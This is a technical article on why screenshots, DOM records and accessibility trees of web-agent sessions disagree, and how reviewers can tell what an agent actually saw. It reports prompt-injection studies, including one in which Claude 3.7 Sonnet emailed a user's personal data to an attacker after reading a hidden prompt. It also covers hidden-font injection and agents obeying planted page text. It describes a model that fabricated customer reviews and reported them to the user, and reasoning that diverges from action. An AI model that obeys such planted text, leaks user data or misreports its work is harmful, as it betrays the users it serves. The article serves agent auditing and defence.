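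In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had permission to send email from a user's Gmail account. The user mentioned personal information in the chat, then uploaded a document containing a disguised prompt to email that information to an attacker. The researchers ran 60 tests for each combination of data and conditions. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the attacker received the data, rounded to whole numbers.

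| Personal data | Direct request | Direct request, after a genuine email task | Request with a plausible excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| Age | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| Phone number | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| Location | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| Social Security number | 0% | Generally refused | 20% |
| Credit card number | 0% | Generally refused | 30% |

After a genuine email task, the model sometimes sent the attacker a message that left out the Social Security or card number. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of success. Each step up in sensitivity, from names to phone numbers to card numbers, cut those odds to about a quarter of their previous value (e^−1.331 ≈ 0.26). Neither the earlier email task (*p* = 0.18) nor the wording (*p* = 0.76) had a significant effect. Those two results are hard to reconcile with the raw percentages in the table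 and the paper's statement that the prompt's design was decisive.

These results probably reveal little about fonts, because a model that receives the stored text gets ordinary words whatever the font. The success rates therefore measure how readily these models obeyed instructions inside a document. Xiong and colleagues compared wording, position, repetition, format and model, but did not compare the font with other ways of hiding the same prompt.

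The font makes the prompt hard for people to find. The text is not transparent, tiny, covered or off the page, so it would pass every visibility test that a browser or testing library applies. Xiong and colleagues also scanned their fonts with 60 antivirus products, and none flagged them. Copying the passage into a plain text editor exposes the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tested AI systems that review scientific papers, used the same kind of font in PDFs and notes that copying the text or parsing the file recovers the hidden prompt.

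The hostile text can be in either record. It was in the screenshot of the LayerX page but in the stored characters of these documents, so a reviewer who always trusted the screenshot would have caught the LayerX page and missed the email attack.

### Text painted on a canvas

A program can draw the total on a canvas by calling `fillText("$85", 420, 610)`. The browser draws those characters at that position and keeps only the pixels, so the total is missing from the DOM.

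ICS MEDIA's *HTML-in-Canvas API* explains that people can't select, copy or search for text drawn this way. The method also draws only a single line, so a program has to calculate a paragraph's line breaks itself.

Developers accept these limits because a canvas gives them fast drawing and control over individual pixels. Chrome for Developers lists Google Docs and Miro among the large applications built around a canvas, and games and charts often use one too. Han includes canvas-only interfaces among the structural obstacles WebFovea encountered.

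A canvas can also make a successful action look like a failure. WebFovea compares a summary of the DOM before and after each action, including the number of elements and the length of the text. If nothing has changed, it reports this to the model. A click that only repaints a canvas doesn't change that summary. Han proposes adding image comparison to catch such changes. A reviewer who compares only the DOM records from before and after a click would also miss them.

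Developers can supply a text alternative by putting ordinary HTML inside the canvas element. The browser doesn't display this fallback content when the canvas works, but screen readers can use it. For a chart, this might be a table of the data. According to ICS MEDIA, few developers provide fallback content, and the main difficulty is keeping it consistent with the picture. Chrome for Developers' *HTML-in-Canvas in Chrome 157* likewise says that developers who want their applications to work with screen readers have to build an invisible copy of the interface and update it by hand.

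Outdated fallback text could produce the checkout conflict without any trick. Suppose the customer adds postage and the program repaints the total as $85, but the developer forgot to have it update the fallback text too. The font is normal, but the DOM record and the accessibility tree still contain the old total of $41, while the screenshot shows the current one.

Other applications put text in ordinary HTML elements that float above the canvas. The text is then in the DOM, but it can become misaligned with the drawing while the user scrolls or zooms. A screenshot taken at that moment might show a chart label next to the wrong bar.

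### HTML inside a canvas

Chrome's HTML-in-Canvas feature lets a canvas display real page elements. It became a standard part of Chrome in version 157, which Chrome Platform Status' *Chrome 157 Release Notes* (2026) scheduled for 3 November 2026. A developer puts HTML inside the canvas element and calls a method that copies the HTML's current appearance onto the canvas. The original elements stay in place, invisible but working, so a person can type into a field or press a button.

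Chrome for Developers expects search, translation and screen readers to work on the text because it is real HTML. Its earlier post on the trial version adds that AI agents can read the text too. This should help text-based agents with canvas applications, but only where developers adopt the feature. ICS MEDIA points out that a pie chart's labels might become readable while its slices remain pixels.

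The feature also creates a new way for the records to differ. ICS MEDIA demonstrates it with a clock. If the page draws the clock only once, the time in the DOM keeps advancing while the canvas still shows the time when it was drawn. The two match only if the page redraws whenever the browser signals a change. In the checkout example, a page might draw the total at $85 and fail to redraw it after the customer switches from delivery to collection. The DOM would correctly contain $41 and the screenshot would still show $85. The mismatch would look the same as one caused by outdated fallback text, but here the DOM would be the newer record. A reviewer would need the records from the steps before and after to tell which had changed.

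To protect privacy, the browser leaves out of the canvas frames from other sites, form values that autofill has suggested but the user hasn't accepted, the colours of visited links, and spelling underlines. If a shop drew its whole page on a canvas, another company's embedded payment form would be missing.

For now this mostly affects Chrome. According to ICS MEDIA, experimental work began in Safari's engine in July 2026, and Mozilla had not stated a position on the feature as of August. Older records may contain different markup, because the trial version identified these canvases with the attribute `layoutsubtree` and the released version uses `content="drawable"`.

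### Text in images and style sheets

Shops often put prices and conditions in pictures, such as a banner that reads "20% off until Friday". The DOM then contains the image's address and perhaps alternative text, a description for people who can't see the image. If the shop replaces the banner but keeps the old description, an agent that reads the DOM may tell the user about last week's discount. Few sighted visitors would notice the mismatch, because browsers normally show alternative text only when an image fails to load.

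An SVG graphic, which describes shapes instead of pixels, can store letters as real text or only as outlines. If it stores only outlines, the DOM record has a list of curves and no characters. *ExpShield* mentions replacing text with SVG graphics as a way to hide part of a page from crawlers.

Some images are also designed to resist software that reads text from pixels. *AIRRI* (2026) describes a system for teachers that draws their material on a canvas, saves it as an image, and alters the lettering and the picture. It also adds changes aimed at AI models, so that students can still read the text but machines extract it less accurately. The DOM of such a page doesn't contain the text and OCR may misread it, so a person has to read the image. A failed OCR reading is therefore poor evidence that the user couldn't read the text.

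Text can also come from a style sheet. CSS lets an author insert words before or after an element through the pseudo-elements `::before` and `::after`. In this constructed example, a travel site stores a price and adds two words to it:

```
<span class="price">$41</span>

.price::after { content: " per person"; }
```

The screen shows "$41 per person", but both `textContent` and `innerText` return "$41", because the style sheet generates "per person" and no text node contains it. An agent that reads either property might report a total of $41 for two travellers when the trip costs $82. The accessibility tree normally includes generated text, so an agent that reads it would probably get the price right. A DOM record may preserve the words if the recorder saved the style sheet or the text that the browser laid out.

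The same gap affects numbered lists. The browser usually generates the numbers, so `innerText` returns the items without them. If a contract on the screen refers to "clause 7", a reviewer working from the extracted text has to count the items to find it.

### Icons without names

Many controls show only a picture. A bin on a button means "delete" to a person, but the structured record may contain only an unnamed button. Android developers can attach a content description, a short name that screen readers speak and many agents receive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured how often developers had done so in Rico (2017) and AndroidControl (2024), two collections of app screens that researchers use to train and test agents.

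Their rule counts a visible element as needing a description if it shows no text of its own and is either an image or something the user can operate. It exempts containers and embedded web pages. Coverage is then

(elements that need a description and have one) / (elements that need one).

In AndroidControl, 837,536 of the 1,462,544 elements that needed a description had one (57.27%), so about 43% had none. In Rico, only 17.74% had one. The two collections cover different sets of apps and used different capture methods, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not treat the difference as a measure of improvement over time.

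The 43% is an upper limit because the software can't distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones, so it counts some that need no description. A screen reader can also sometimes find a name elsewhere, such as in the text of an element inside the button. Tappable graphics with no text are a stricter test, since a user can do something with every one of them. In AndroidControl, 62.75% of these had a description, so roughly 37% did not.

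Input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches were the least likely to have a description. About 73% had none, or 69% if the grey hint text in an empty field counts as one. The structured record of a form may therefore show that an agent ticked a box but not what the box was for, which a reviewer can often learn only from the screenshot.

Success rates from existing benchmarks may understate the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked at the elements people touched while demonstrating tasks for AndroidControl. Of the tappable graphics with no text that people touched, 69.96% had descriptions, 9 percentage points more than untouched ones on the same screens. About 3.5 points of the difference came from which element people touched on a screen, and the rest from which screens the tasks visited. An agent tested on these tasks therefore faces icons that are somewhat better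 labelled than average. Whether this inflates its score depends on which icons it has to use in practice, which the data can't show.

These figures come from Android apps, and the rate on websites could be quite different. On the web, an element's accessible name can also differ from what is on the screen, because a developer can set it with the attribute `aria-label`, which normally takes precedence over the visible text. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) searched 38 live websites for several kinds of natural mismatch, including visible elements whose `aria-label` neither contained the displayed text nor formed part of it. That test would flag a button that shows "Reserve" but is named "Book now", which is harmless, and also one that shows "Continue" but is named "Start paid plan". An agent that reads the accessibility tree would know about the charge before pressing the second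 button, but a person looking at the screen would not.

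## Disagreements that the recorder creates

A recorder can produce the conflict between $85 and $41 even when the page hides nothing and uses an ordinary font. It may save the screenshot and the DOM record at different moments, leave part of the page out of one of them, shrink the screenshot, or generate the screenshot later from the saved page. Any of these faults can look like hidden text or a misreading by the agent, so a reviewer should rule them out before blaming the page or the agent.

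### Two captures at different moments

Suppose the recorder copies the DOM at 0 milliseconds, when the total is $41. At 100 milliseconds the shop's server replies with the cost of postage, and a script changes the total to $85. The recorder takes its screenshot at 180 milliseconds. The DOM record contains $41 and the screenshot shows $85, and both are accurate for the moment they were captured. It is a mistake to treat them as records of the same moment, but an easy one to make if both files have the same step number and neither has a timestamp.

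The agent's software may have read the page at yet another moment. If it read the page at 50 milliseconds, the answer of $41 was correct then but out of date 50 milliseconds later.

Even a short gap between the screenshot and the DOM capture can cause disagreements over a long session. If a total changes every ten seconds and the two captures are 180 milliseconds apart, the total will change between captures in about 1.8% of steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of this happening at least once is about 60% (1 − 0.982⁵⁰), assuming the steps' timings are independent.

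Some gaps are much longer. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that building the accessibility tree for an agent working in desktop applications took from 3 to 26 seconds. Programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite, took the longest. A browser can usually copy a web page much faster, but with a three-second gap, the page would change between the two captures in 30% of the steps in the example above.

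A slow read records the page over a span of time. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), who collected screenshots and element lists to train computer-use agents in *ScaleCUA*, note that web elements can change while the software is still reading them. For example, the controls on a video player disappear when the pointer stops moving, so the list may include a pause button that the screenshot lacks. Their software waits for the page to stabilise, then holds the pointer over the video to keep the controls visible. This makes the records agree, but it also changes the page by showing controls that a person who left the mouse alone would not have seen.

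Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomicity for Agents* that browsers have no standard way for outside software to freeze a page while an agent decides what to do. They tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed between the agent's observation and its action. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, but the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All ten agents failed on at least one of the three kinds of change tested.

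If a price rises from $500 to $700 after the recorder saves the screenshot and the DOM but before the agent's click arrives, both records will show $500 and the charge will be $700. To a reviewer, it would look as if the agent had misread the price, unless the recorder had also saved the page as it was when the click arrived.

### Waiting for the page to settle

One remedy is to delay both captures until the page stops changing. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which turns interactive web apps into programming tasks, waits up to 10 seconds for all network requests to finish and for the DOM to stay the same for 400 milliseconds. On the checkout page, where the total changes at 100 milliseconds, both captures would then happen at 500 milliseconds or later and contain $85.

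A screenshot may show an unfinished page even after the DOM has stopped changing. *Visual regression testing*, a page in the documentation for the web testing tool Vitest, notes that images, animations, fonts and layout take time to settle. A font that loads late can change the shape of every digit on the screen without changing any text in the DOM.

Waiting also means that if the agent read the page at 50 milliseconds, a settled record from 500 milliseconds describes a page the agent did not receive. Some pages never settle. *ProgramDistill* excludes recordings that fail to settle in time, which works for building a set of test tasks but doesn't help a reviewer who has to explain one particular purchase.

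### Bracketing the screenshot

A recorder that can't pause the page can at least check whether the page changed while it was recording. It saves the DOM before and after taking the screenshot, then compares the two DOM records.

| First DOM record | Screenshot | Second DOM record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41 | $85 | $85 | The total changed before the screenshot |
| $41 | $41 | $85 | The total changed after the screenshot, or the browser had not yet drawn the change |
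| $41 | $85 | $41 | Something other than a single change, such as hidden text, a remapped font or a canvas |

In the race described above, a second DOM record at 200 milliseconds would contain $85, and timing would account for the whole conflict.

If the brackets are equal, the page stored the same total at both ends of the interval. This rules out a single lasting change, but the total could have changed to $85 and back in between. For example, a shop might display the full price while its server checks a voucher, then restore the discount. A shorter interval makes this less likely.

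A screenshot can also be out of date even when the DOM records taken just before and after it match. Chrome sometimes keeps displaying content it rendered earlier, so if a total fell from $85 to $41 just before the first DOM record, the screenshot could still show $85. A second screenshot a moment later would normally show $41. If a remapped font were instead making the DOM's $41 appear as $85, the second screenshot would still show $85.

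A running log would catch a value that changes and then changes back. Jiang and colleagues monitor the page with two browser features while the agent plans its next action. MutationObserver reports added or removed elements and changed text or attributes, and ResizeObserver reports changes in element size. They use these reports to cancel an action if the page has changed, but a recorder could save the same reports with timestamps. A total that went from $41 to $85 and back would then leave two entries.

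The setup would need some changes for this purpose. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour to reduce noise, but that change alone can hide text. It also can't detect changes inside frames from other sites, and neither feature reports what a program draws on a canvas.

Requiring two whole DOM records to match would often fail on live pages, where an advert or a clock may change at any time. *WebOperator* (2025), a web agent that sometimes returns to an earlier page and must confirm that its state is the same, avoids this problem by marking the element it was about to use. When it returns, it looks for that element and checks it in context, without requiring the rest of the accessibility tree to match. For a bracket around the checkout page, the equivalent is to compare the total, its label and the lines of the order summary. A missing element identifier does not prove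 that the content changed, because a page can delete the summary and rebuild it with the same figures under new identifiers.

Some common tools already save something close to a bracket. Playwright's *Trace viewer* describes recordings with DOM snapshots from before, during and after each action. The first and last snapshots should differ for a click on "Add postage", because the click happens between them. The screenshots are in a separate film strip, so a reviewer has to match them to the snapshots by time.

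The default setting in Vitest's *Trace View* could mislead a reviewer more seriously. For a failed test, it keeps every step but only one DOM snapshot, taken at the end. A reviewer who selects an early step therefore sees the page as it was at the end of the test.

### The DOM fingerprint

Saving and comparing full DOM records at every step takes storage and time, so some software compares a short summary instead. WebFovea compares what Han calls a "DOM fingerprint" before and after each action. The fingerprint consists of the page's address and title, the number of nodes, the length of the text, the scroll position and which element has keyboard focus.

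Han preferred this fingerprint to comparing screenshots because a ticking clock or a rotating carousel changes the pixels whatever the agent does. If screenshots were compared, a click on a dead button beside a clock would look successful. When the clock goes from 12:41 to 12:42, the page still has the same number of nodes and characters, so the fingerprint stays the same.

The amounts $41 and $85 both have three characters, so the fingerprint would miss the change that caused the conflict on the checkout page. It would detect a rise from $95 to $105, which adds a character.

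Han had this problem with tooltips, the small labels that appear when the pointer is over part of a chart. WebFovea missed the change when one tooltip replaced another of the same length. He added a hash of the page's text, a short code that changes if almost any character does, but uses it only for hovers and for actions on SVG graphics and canvases. Using it for every action would presumably bring back the problem with clocks. The hash also can't detect new text on a canvas.

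Embedded frames caused a different failure. The fingerprint originally covered only the main page, so WebFovea reported no change after a successful click inside a frame, and the model abandoned the action. Han added a fingerprint of the frame that receives the click. He also stopped counting keyboard focus moving into a frame as a change, since every click on a frame moves focus there.

The repaired version helped with a task on the Fragile States Index that WebFovea had never solved before. The site displays its data in an embedded dashboard. The agent clicked "Bolivia" twice without effect. After the second click, the frame's fingerprint had not changed, so the software sent the click directly to the element inside the frame, and the dashboard updated.

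A changed fingerprint is good evidence that the page changed, but not that the action caused the change. An unchanged fingerprint is much weaker evidence that the page stayed the same, especially when the disputed value is a short number.

### Menus, frames and areas that one record lacks

When someone opens a dropdown on a web page, the browser often draws the options outside the page, so a tool that captures only the page shows the dropdown as closed. In one task Han describes, the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up because the options never appeared in its screenshots. Anthropic similarly warns developers that a model can seem bad at a task because it can't see menus that the operating system draws.

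The DOM record of the same step normally contains every option in the list. If the user wanted the cheapest delivery, a reviewer with both files might conclude that the agent ignored a visible "Standard, $4" option, when the agent had received only an image of the closed dropdown. A capture of the whole display would usually show what was on the screen.

Liu and colleagues found the same gap in Playwright and in Selenium, a similar automation tool. The tools' page screenshots also leave out browser dialogs, such as a box that asks the user to confirm a deletion. To capture the missing elements, they used scripts that alter the page. One script expands each dropdown so its options appear as part of the page, then restores it. Another dismisses each real dialog and replaces it with a lookalike whose buttons do nothing.

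The replacement dialog gives the agent something to see, but it makes both records less faithful to the site. The DOM record contains a dialog that the shop's developers didn't write, and the screenshot shows buttons that couldn't have cancelled anything. A reviewer who doesn't know about the replacement could blame the site for a broken "Cancel" button.

Embedded frames more often go missing from the DOM record. Chrome treats a frame from another site as a separate target for its debugging interface, so a recorder has to connect to each one. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a study of security for browser agents, did this on 1,270 pages with 15,968 frames from other sites, or nearly 13 per page. The software failed to capture 114 frames (0.7%) before they closed. If each was on a different page, 9% of the pages had an incomplete record. The software logged these frames as uncaptured,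 so a reader can tell a missing frame from an empty one.

Frames can cause confusion even when the recorder captures them. Each browser process numbers its own elements, so element 57 in the shop's page and element 57 in the payment form may be unrelated. *What It Is, Not What It Says* avoids mix-ups by adding a billion to the numbers in the first frame, two billion in the second, and so on.

Some tools, such as Vitest, leave the contents of every frame out of their DOM snapshots. If a payment company's form sits in a frame and displays an $85 total, the screenshot shows the total but the DOM record has only an empty frame.

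The screenshot usually omits the area outside the viewport. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a web agent trained on recordings of the full DOM. Those recordings contain no scrolling, because every element was available wherever it was on the page. When the agent worked on test sites, its software had to check whether each target was inside the window and scroll to it if not. In recordings like these, a click on a link far below the window is normal, so the link's absence from the screenshot isn't evidence that the agent made a mistake.

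### What resizing does to small text

WebFovea took screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, but none of the 1,312 clicks in its first full run landed more than 1,440 pixels from the left edge or 810 from the top. Han sent the model a test image with six markers at known positions. The model's coordinates were too small by a factor of about 1.32 horizontally and 1.35 vertically, which is consistent with the model seeing an image of roughly 1440 by 810. The model provider's interface had been shrinking each screenshot before the model received it.

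Resizing reduces the screenshot to three quarters of its original width and height, so 12-pixel text becomes 9-pixel text. A digit is usually about 70% as tall as the font size, so its height falls from about 8 pixels to about 6, and it keeps only 56% of its pixels (0.75²). At that size, a model could plausibly read $85 as $35 or $86. It would be much less likely to read it as $41, so resizing alone is a poor explanation for the checkout conflict.

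Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives an exact rule for this resizing. Models on its standard tier accept images with sides of up to 1,568 pixels that fit within 1,568 squares of 28 by 28 pixels. The largest version of a 1920 by 1080 screenshot within both limits is 1456 by 819, which uses 52 × 30 = 1,560 squares. Models on the high-resolution tier accept the original. The same text in a saved screenshot can therefore be 9 pixels high for one model and 12 for another. For images in ordinary messages, a developer can choose to get an error instead of silent resizing. A recorder that keeps only the original file can't show this difference in text size, although the agent works from the resized image.

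Resizing a screenshot also changes the coordinates of everything in it. Before Han corrected the scale, clicks on three targets on a real page missed by 122 to 189 pixels. Afterwards, they landed within 5 pixels. The model's coordinates had been accurate for the smaller image, but the software had applied them to the larger one. A reviewer who marked the original clicks on the full-size screenshot would see the agent clicking in the wrong place.

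High-resolution displays add another conversion. According to Anthropic, screenshots on a Mac often have two pixels for every unit of the page's coordinates. If the page hasn't scrolled and the DOM record puts the total at (600, 400), the total appears at (1200, 800) in the screenshot. Someone who looks at (600, 400) in the screenshot may find a different figure and report a conflict that doesn't exist. Anthropic also says that Claude Code, its coding tool, shrinks a Mac screenshot of 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887. Text at 12 units is 24 pixels in the original screenshot and about 9.5 in the image the model receives.

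### Pictures made from a saved page

Many tools save the DOM and redraw the page when someone opens the recording, so a reviewer may be looking at a picture that wasn't captured during the step. It looks like a screenshot, but the browser builds it from the DOM record and whatever files it can still find. Its agreement with the DOM record therefore doesn't independently confirm that record.

According to Vitest's documentation, its redrawn pages leave frames empty and, by default, canvases too. The snapshot omits font files and background images, and it stores ordinary images only if the developer turns that option on, so the browser requests the missing files from their original addresses. If a shop has since replaced a banner at the same address, a recording from last week may show this week's offer.

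If the remapped font from the checkout example is missing, the redrawn page shows $41 in a substitute font. The DOM record and the picture then agree on a figure that was never on the screen.

Saving the page's resources with it helps, but the redrawn page can still differ from the original. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) tested accessibility checkers on 24 pages they had saved as self-contained files. They caution that opening such a file doesn't necessarily reproduce the original service's login, remote requests, timers or changes of state. If a total depended on a reply from the server, the redrawn page may keep the old figure or show an error.

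Redrawn pages are still useful for testing an explanation. If the redrawn checkout page shows $85 although the price element contains $41, the saved styles may be enough to explain the conflict, and the reviewer can look for the rule responsible. If it shows $41, the test is inconclusive, because the conflict may have depended on a font, script or server reply that is missing from the redrawn page.

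### What to store with each step

- The start and end time of every DOM capture and screenshot, and the time of the agent's action, all from the same clock.
- A second DOM record from after the screenshot, with a log of changes if the recorder kept one.
- Any rule for waiting until the page settled, and whether the time limit ran out first.
- Whether the screenshot covers the page, the browser window or the whole display.
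- A list of embedded frames, including those the recorder failed to capture.
- The size of the viewport, the scroll position and the number of screenshot pixels per page unit.
- The size of the original screenshot, the size of the image sent to the model, and which of the two the click coordinates refer to.
- Anything the recorder did to the page, such as expanding a menu, replacing a dialog or holding the pointer over a video.
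- Whether each picture is a live capture or a later drawing, and which fonts, images and canvas contents the recorder saved.

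## What the agent saw

The saved agent input is the authority on what the model received. The model received neither the full DOM record nor the full-size screenshot of the checkout page, so these can only suggest what the input contained. Even if both are accurate and date from the same instant, they aren't enough to determine whether the agent misread the total.

### Why the saved input is the authority

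A model's reply depends on the model, its input and some randomness in generating text, so a page can affect the reply only through the input. If the input for the checkout step contained $85 but not $41, the model did not get $41 from the page at that step, even if $41 appears in the DOM record.

The recorder and the agent's software read the page separately and keep different parts of it. In *Can AI Agents Actually Use Your Website?*, a test by WordLift, which sells search-optimisation tools, the software in several setups removed every script element before the page reached the model. One of those elements held the product details, in a standard format that search engines read, so the model never received them. WordLift also found that some sessions labelled "browser" ran no JavaScript and behaved more like a program that downloads text. If a script fills in the checkout total, an agent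 in such a session would receive a page without the total, while a DOM record from an ordinary browser would include it.

Screenshots can mislead in the same way. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on copies of six popular sites. Their software logged screenshots and accessibility trees, but the agents in the main experiment received only the trees, so the screenshots don't show what those agents saw.

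A useful saved input contains the whole request: the standing instructions, the user's task, the earlier messages, the page text and the images as sent. The earlier messages matter because the $41 might come from a note the agent made three pages ago. The input should also be saved as late as possible before it reaches the model. Han's agent sent full-size screenshots that the model provider's interface then shrank, so a log kept by the agent's own software would have contained the full-size images instead of the ones the model received.

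If nobody saved the agent's input, a reviewer can sometimes rebuild it by running the agent's extraction code on the saved page. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site*, Playwright can print a page's accessibility tree as text that is almost exactly what an agent receives through Playwright MCP, Microsoft's connector between models and browsers. The accuracy of a rebuilt input depends on whether the saved page is complete and the software version is the same, so the reviewer should label it as a reconstruction.

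### What each kind of agent receives

The table compares what four agent designs receive from five pieces of page content. The text-only agent here reads the accessibility tree, and the combined agent receives that tree and a plain screenshot. A marked screenshot has numbered boxes around the elements the agent can click.

| On the page | Text-only | Screenshot-only | Marked screenshot | Combined |
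|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text under `display: none` | Usually no | No | No | Usually no |
| White text on white | Yes | No | Only if the software also sends element text | Yes, as text |
| `$41` that a font draws as $85 | $41 | $85 | $85, and $41 if the software also sends element text | Both |
| $85 painted on a canvas | No, unless the developer supplied fallback text | $85 | $85, but with no box of its own | $85, from the image |
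| A "Continue" button named "Start paid plan" | "Start paid plan" | "Continue" | "Continue", and the name if the software also sends it | Both |

The input to text-only agents varies a good deal. An agent that receives the full HTML also gets comments and `display: none` text. All text-only agents lose some of the page's layout. Vardanyan notes that many sites put tooltips and helper text at the very end of the page, with nothing in the structure to connect them to the control they describe. A person might see "Non-refundable" next to the payment button, while the agent receives it after the footer. An agent that ignored this warning did receive it, but wasn't shown that it applied to that button.

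A screenshot-only agent doesn't receive text hidden from the screen, but it does receive any visible text, including instructions like those on the LayerX page. It can also misclick after reading the page correctly. Vardanyan found that vision models often miss small targets, such as the 24-pixel cells of a calendar. If an agent books the 15th when the user asked for the 14th, the cause may be a misclick rather than a conflict between the records.

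To make a marked screenshot, the software finds the clickable elements in the DOM, works out their positions, and draws a numbered box around each one. The model replies with something like "click 5", and the software looks up the element with that number. The boxes come from the DOM and the picture beneath them comes from the screen, so the two can disagree within a single image. With the transparent "Confirm order" button that lies over a visible "Cancel" button, box 5 might appear to surround "Cancel" while the number refers to "Confirm order". A reviewer would need both the marked image and the list that matches numbers to elements, and a recorder that takes its own clean screenshot saves neither. According to Vardanyan, the labels overlap on dense pages and can make the image unreadable. A label could also cover the digits of a price.

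Only the combined agent receives both versions of a disputed figure, so its model has to deal with the conflict itself. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* illustrates the benefit of using both sources with a plain `div` element that a developer has styled and programmed as a button. The DOM may not show that it is a button, and the screenshot doesn't show what it will do. The drawback is that each source can contain its own kind of deceptive text. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that giving an agent more ways to perceive a page gives attackers more ways to attack.

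### How current agents observe pages

Reviewers can't reliably infer an agent's input from who made it. Google's documentation, for example, describes three different inputs. Its guide to its computer use tool describes sending the model a screenshot. Its advice to web developers on web.dev says modern agents combine the DOM and accessibility tree with a visual rendering. Its documentation for Lighthouse, a tool that scores web pages, states that "Agents rely on the accessibility tree as their primary data model" (quoted in a June 2026 update to Roselli (2025), *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*). These passages cover different products, or agents in general, so they don't necessarily contradict one another.

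The other large developers also differ in what they send the model. Anthropic's computer use tool works from screenshots, while OpenAI's visitor-badge example sends only page text and a list of controls. Microsoft's Playwright MCP normally supplies accessibility snapshots instead of screenshots. Vardanyan's own agent sends accessibility snapshots and adds images selectively, so the model may receive an image at one step but not the next.

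ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's former browser, shows how hard it is to tell from the outside what an agent saw. OpenAI said that Atlas used ARIA labels and roles, the names and functions that developers attach to elements for screen readers, and Roselli criticised the company for asking site owners to add more of them. Vardanyan tested Atlas in October 2025, saw it struggle for minutes with a simple calendar, and judged its behaviour consistent with an agent that works from screenshots. Both accounts could be right if Atlas combined the two sources. OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Browsers Are Backward Because Agents Never Needed The Visual Layer*, so nobody can now rerun an old session to find out.

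### Received, used and relied on

Knowing that a figure was in the input still leaves open whether it affected what the agent did. Three words help to keep the claims apart:

- The agent *received* a piece of information if it was in the agent input.
- The agent *used* it if changing it changes how often the agent takes the action.
- The agent *relied on* it if, without it, the agent would usually have done something else.

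Suppose an agent books a particular hotel in 95% of runs, and in 80% of runs after someone lowers the hotel's star rating in the input. The agent used the rating but did not rely on it, since it would probably have booked the hotel even with the lower rating.

The saved input shows what the agent received, but not why it gave its answer. An agent that received $41 as text and $85 in the image, and answered $41, may have preferred the text, misread the image, or copied the figure from an earlier message. Finding out which happened requires an experiment.

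### Rerunning the step with one channel changed

In a counterfactual test, the reviewer edits the disputed information in one channel of the saved input, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the step many times with each version. The reviewer then measures how often the agent takes the action in question.

The reviewer should edit the saved input rather than the live page, because changing the text in a live page normally changes the pixels too, which would alter both channels. The reviewer also has to change every copy of the figure in the edited channel, including any in a price breakdown or an element's accessible name. The other channel and the earlier messages stay the same. Each run should stop at the model's reply, before the software carries it out, so that the software doesn't place the order forty times.

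In this invented example, the user told a combined agent to pay if the total was under $50, and the agent pressed "Pay". The reviewer builds all four combinations of text and image and runs the agent 20 times on each.

| Total in the text | Total in the image | Runs in which the agent pressed "Pay" |
|---|---|---|
| $41 | $85 (the original step) | 18 of 20 |
| $85 | $85 | 3 of 20 |
| $41 | $41 | 19 of 20 |
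| $85 | $41 | 5 of 20 |

Editing the text while keeping the original image cuts the rate from 90% to 15%. If the edit had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about three times in a million (Fisher's exact test). So the agent relied on the text. Editing the image changes the count by one run in one case and two in the other, which could easily be chance. The agent received the image, but these runs provide no good evidence that it used the total shown there.

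Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the press rate. With 18 presses out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so a modest effect of the image could go unnoticed. Running each version only once would be less reliable still, because at the rates in the first two rows, a single pair of runs would show the expected pattern (a press with $41 in the text and none with $85) only about 77% of the time.

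The test can show only that the text probably caused the press that the user complained about, because the agent pressed "Pay" in 3 of 20 runs even when both channels contained $85. The test also needs the same model version and settings as the original step, which may no longer be available.

Removing the screenshot or the DOM text entirely is simpler than editing it, and shows what the agent would do with only the other. But an agent built to receive both may behave oddly when one is missing, so an edit that keeps the input format is the fairer comparison.

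### Why one run and one explanation are weak evidence

Runs can vary even when the setup is the same. Korgul and colleagues describe two runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash met the same planted instruction in the same calendar task. In one run it decided that it needed to click the link, as the page instructed, and in the other it called the link a distraction and ignored it. Only the random seed differed, and they ran their experiments at temperature 0, which is meant to minimize randomness. The averages were much steadier, with attack success rates differing by less than 3% across three runs of 120 sampled tasks. A benchmark can therefore report a stable rate even when individual outcomes change between runs, and a reviewer is usually asking about an individual case.

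An agent's explanation of why it acted is weak evidence of what it saw. In one of Korgul and colleagues' traces, GPT-5 scrolled through an email six times and then clicked a planted button without giving any reasoning. The planted text included an instruction to keep narration brief, which may be why. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, made up ten customer reviews and reported them to the user before clicking the planted button. If an agent can report reviews that were in neither the screenshot nor the DOM, its account of where it found a price also needs checking.

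What an agent writes can also differ from what it does. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at each step after agents on Android phones encountered an attack. With one model, GLM-4.6V, in one of the two agent frameworks tested, about 30% of these steps combined reasoning that adopted the attacker's goal with an action that did nothing to advance it. An automated evaluator classified the steps, so the exact figure is uncertain.

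A reviewer can still use an explanation to choose what to test. If the agent wrote that the order summary showed a total of $41, the reviewer can edit the order summary and see whether the agent's action changes.

### Which channel agents follow

In *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, from the consultancy MERJ, Zecchini (2026) describes a test page with two buttons whose ARIA labels were misleading. The task was to save a document, and one agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs. This is unlikely to be luck, since even an agent that clicked "Cancel" first 89% of the time would do so in all 25 runs only about 5% of the time.

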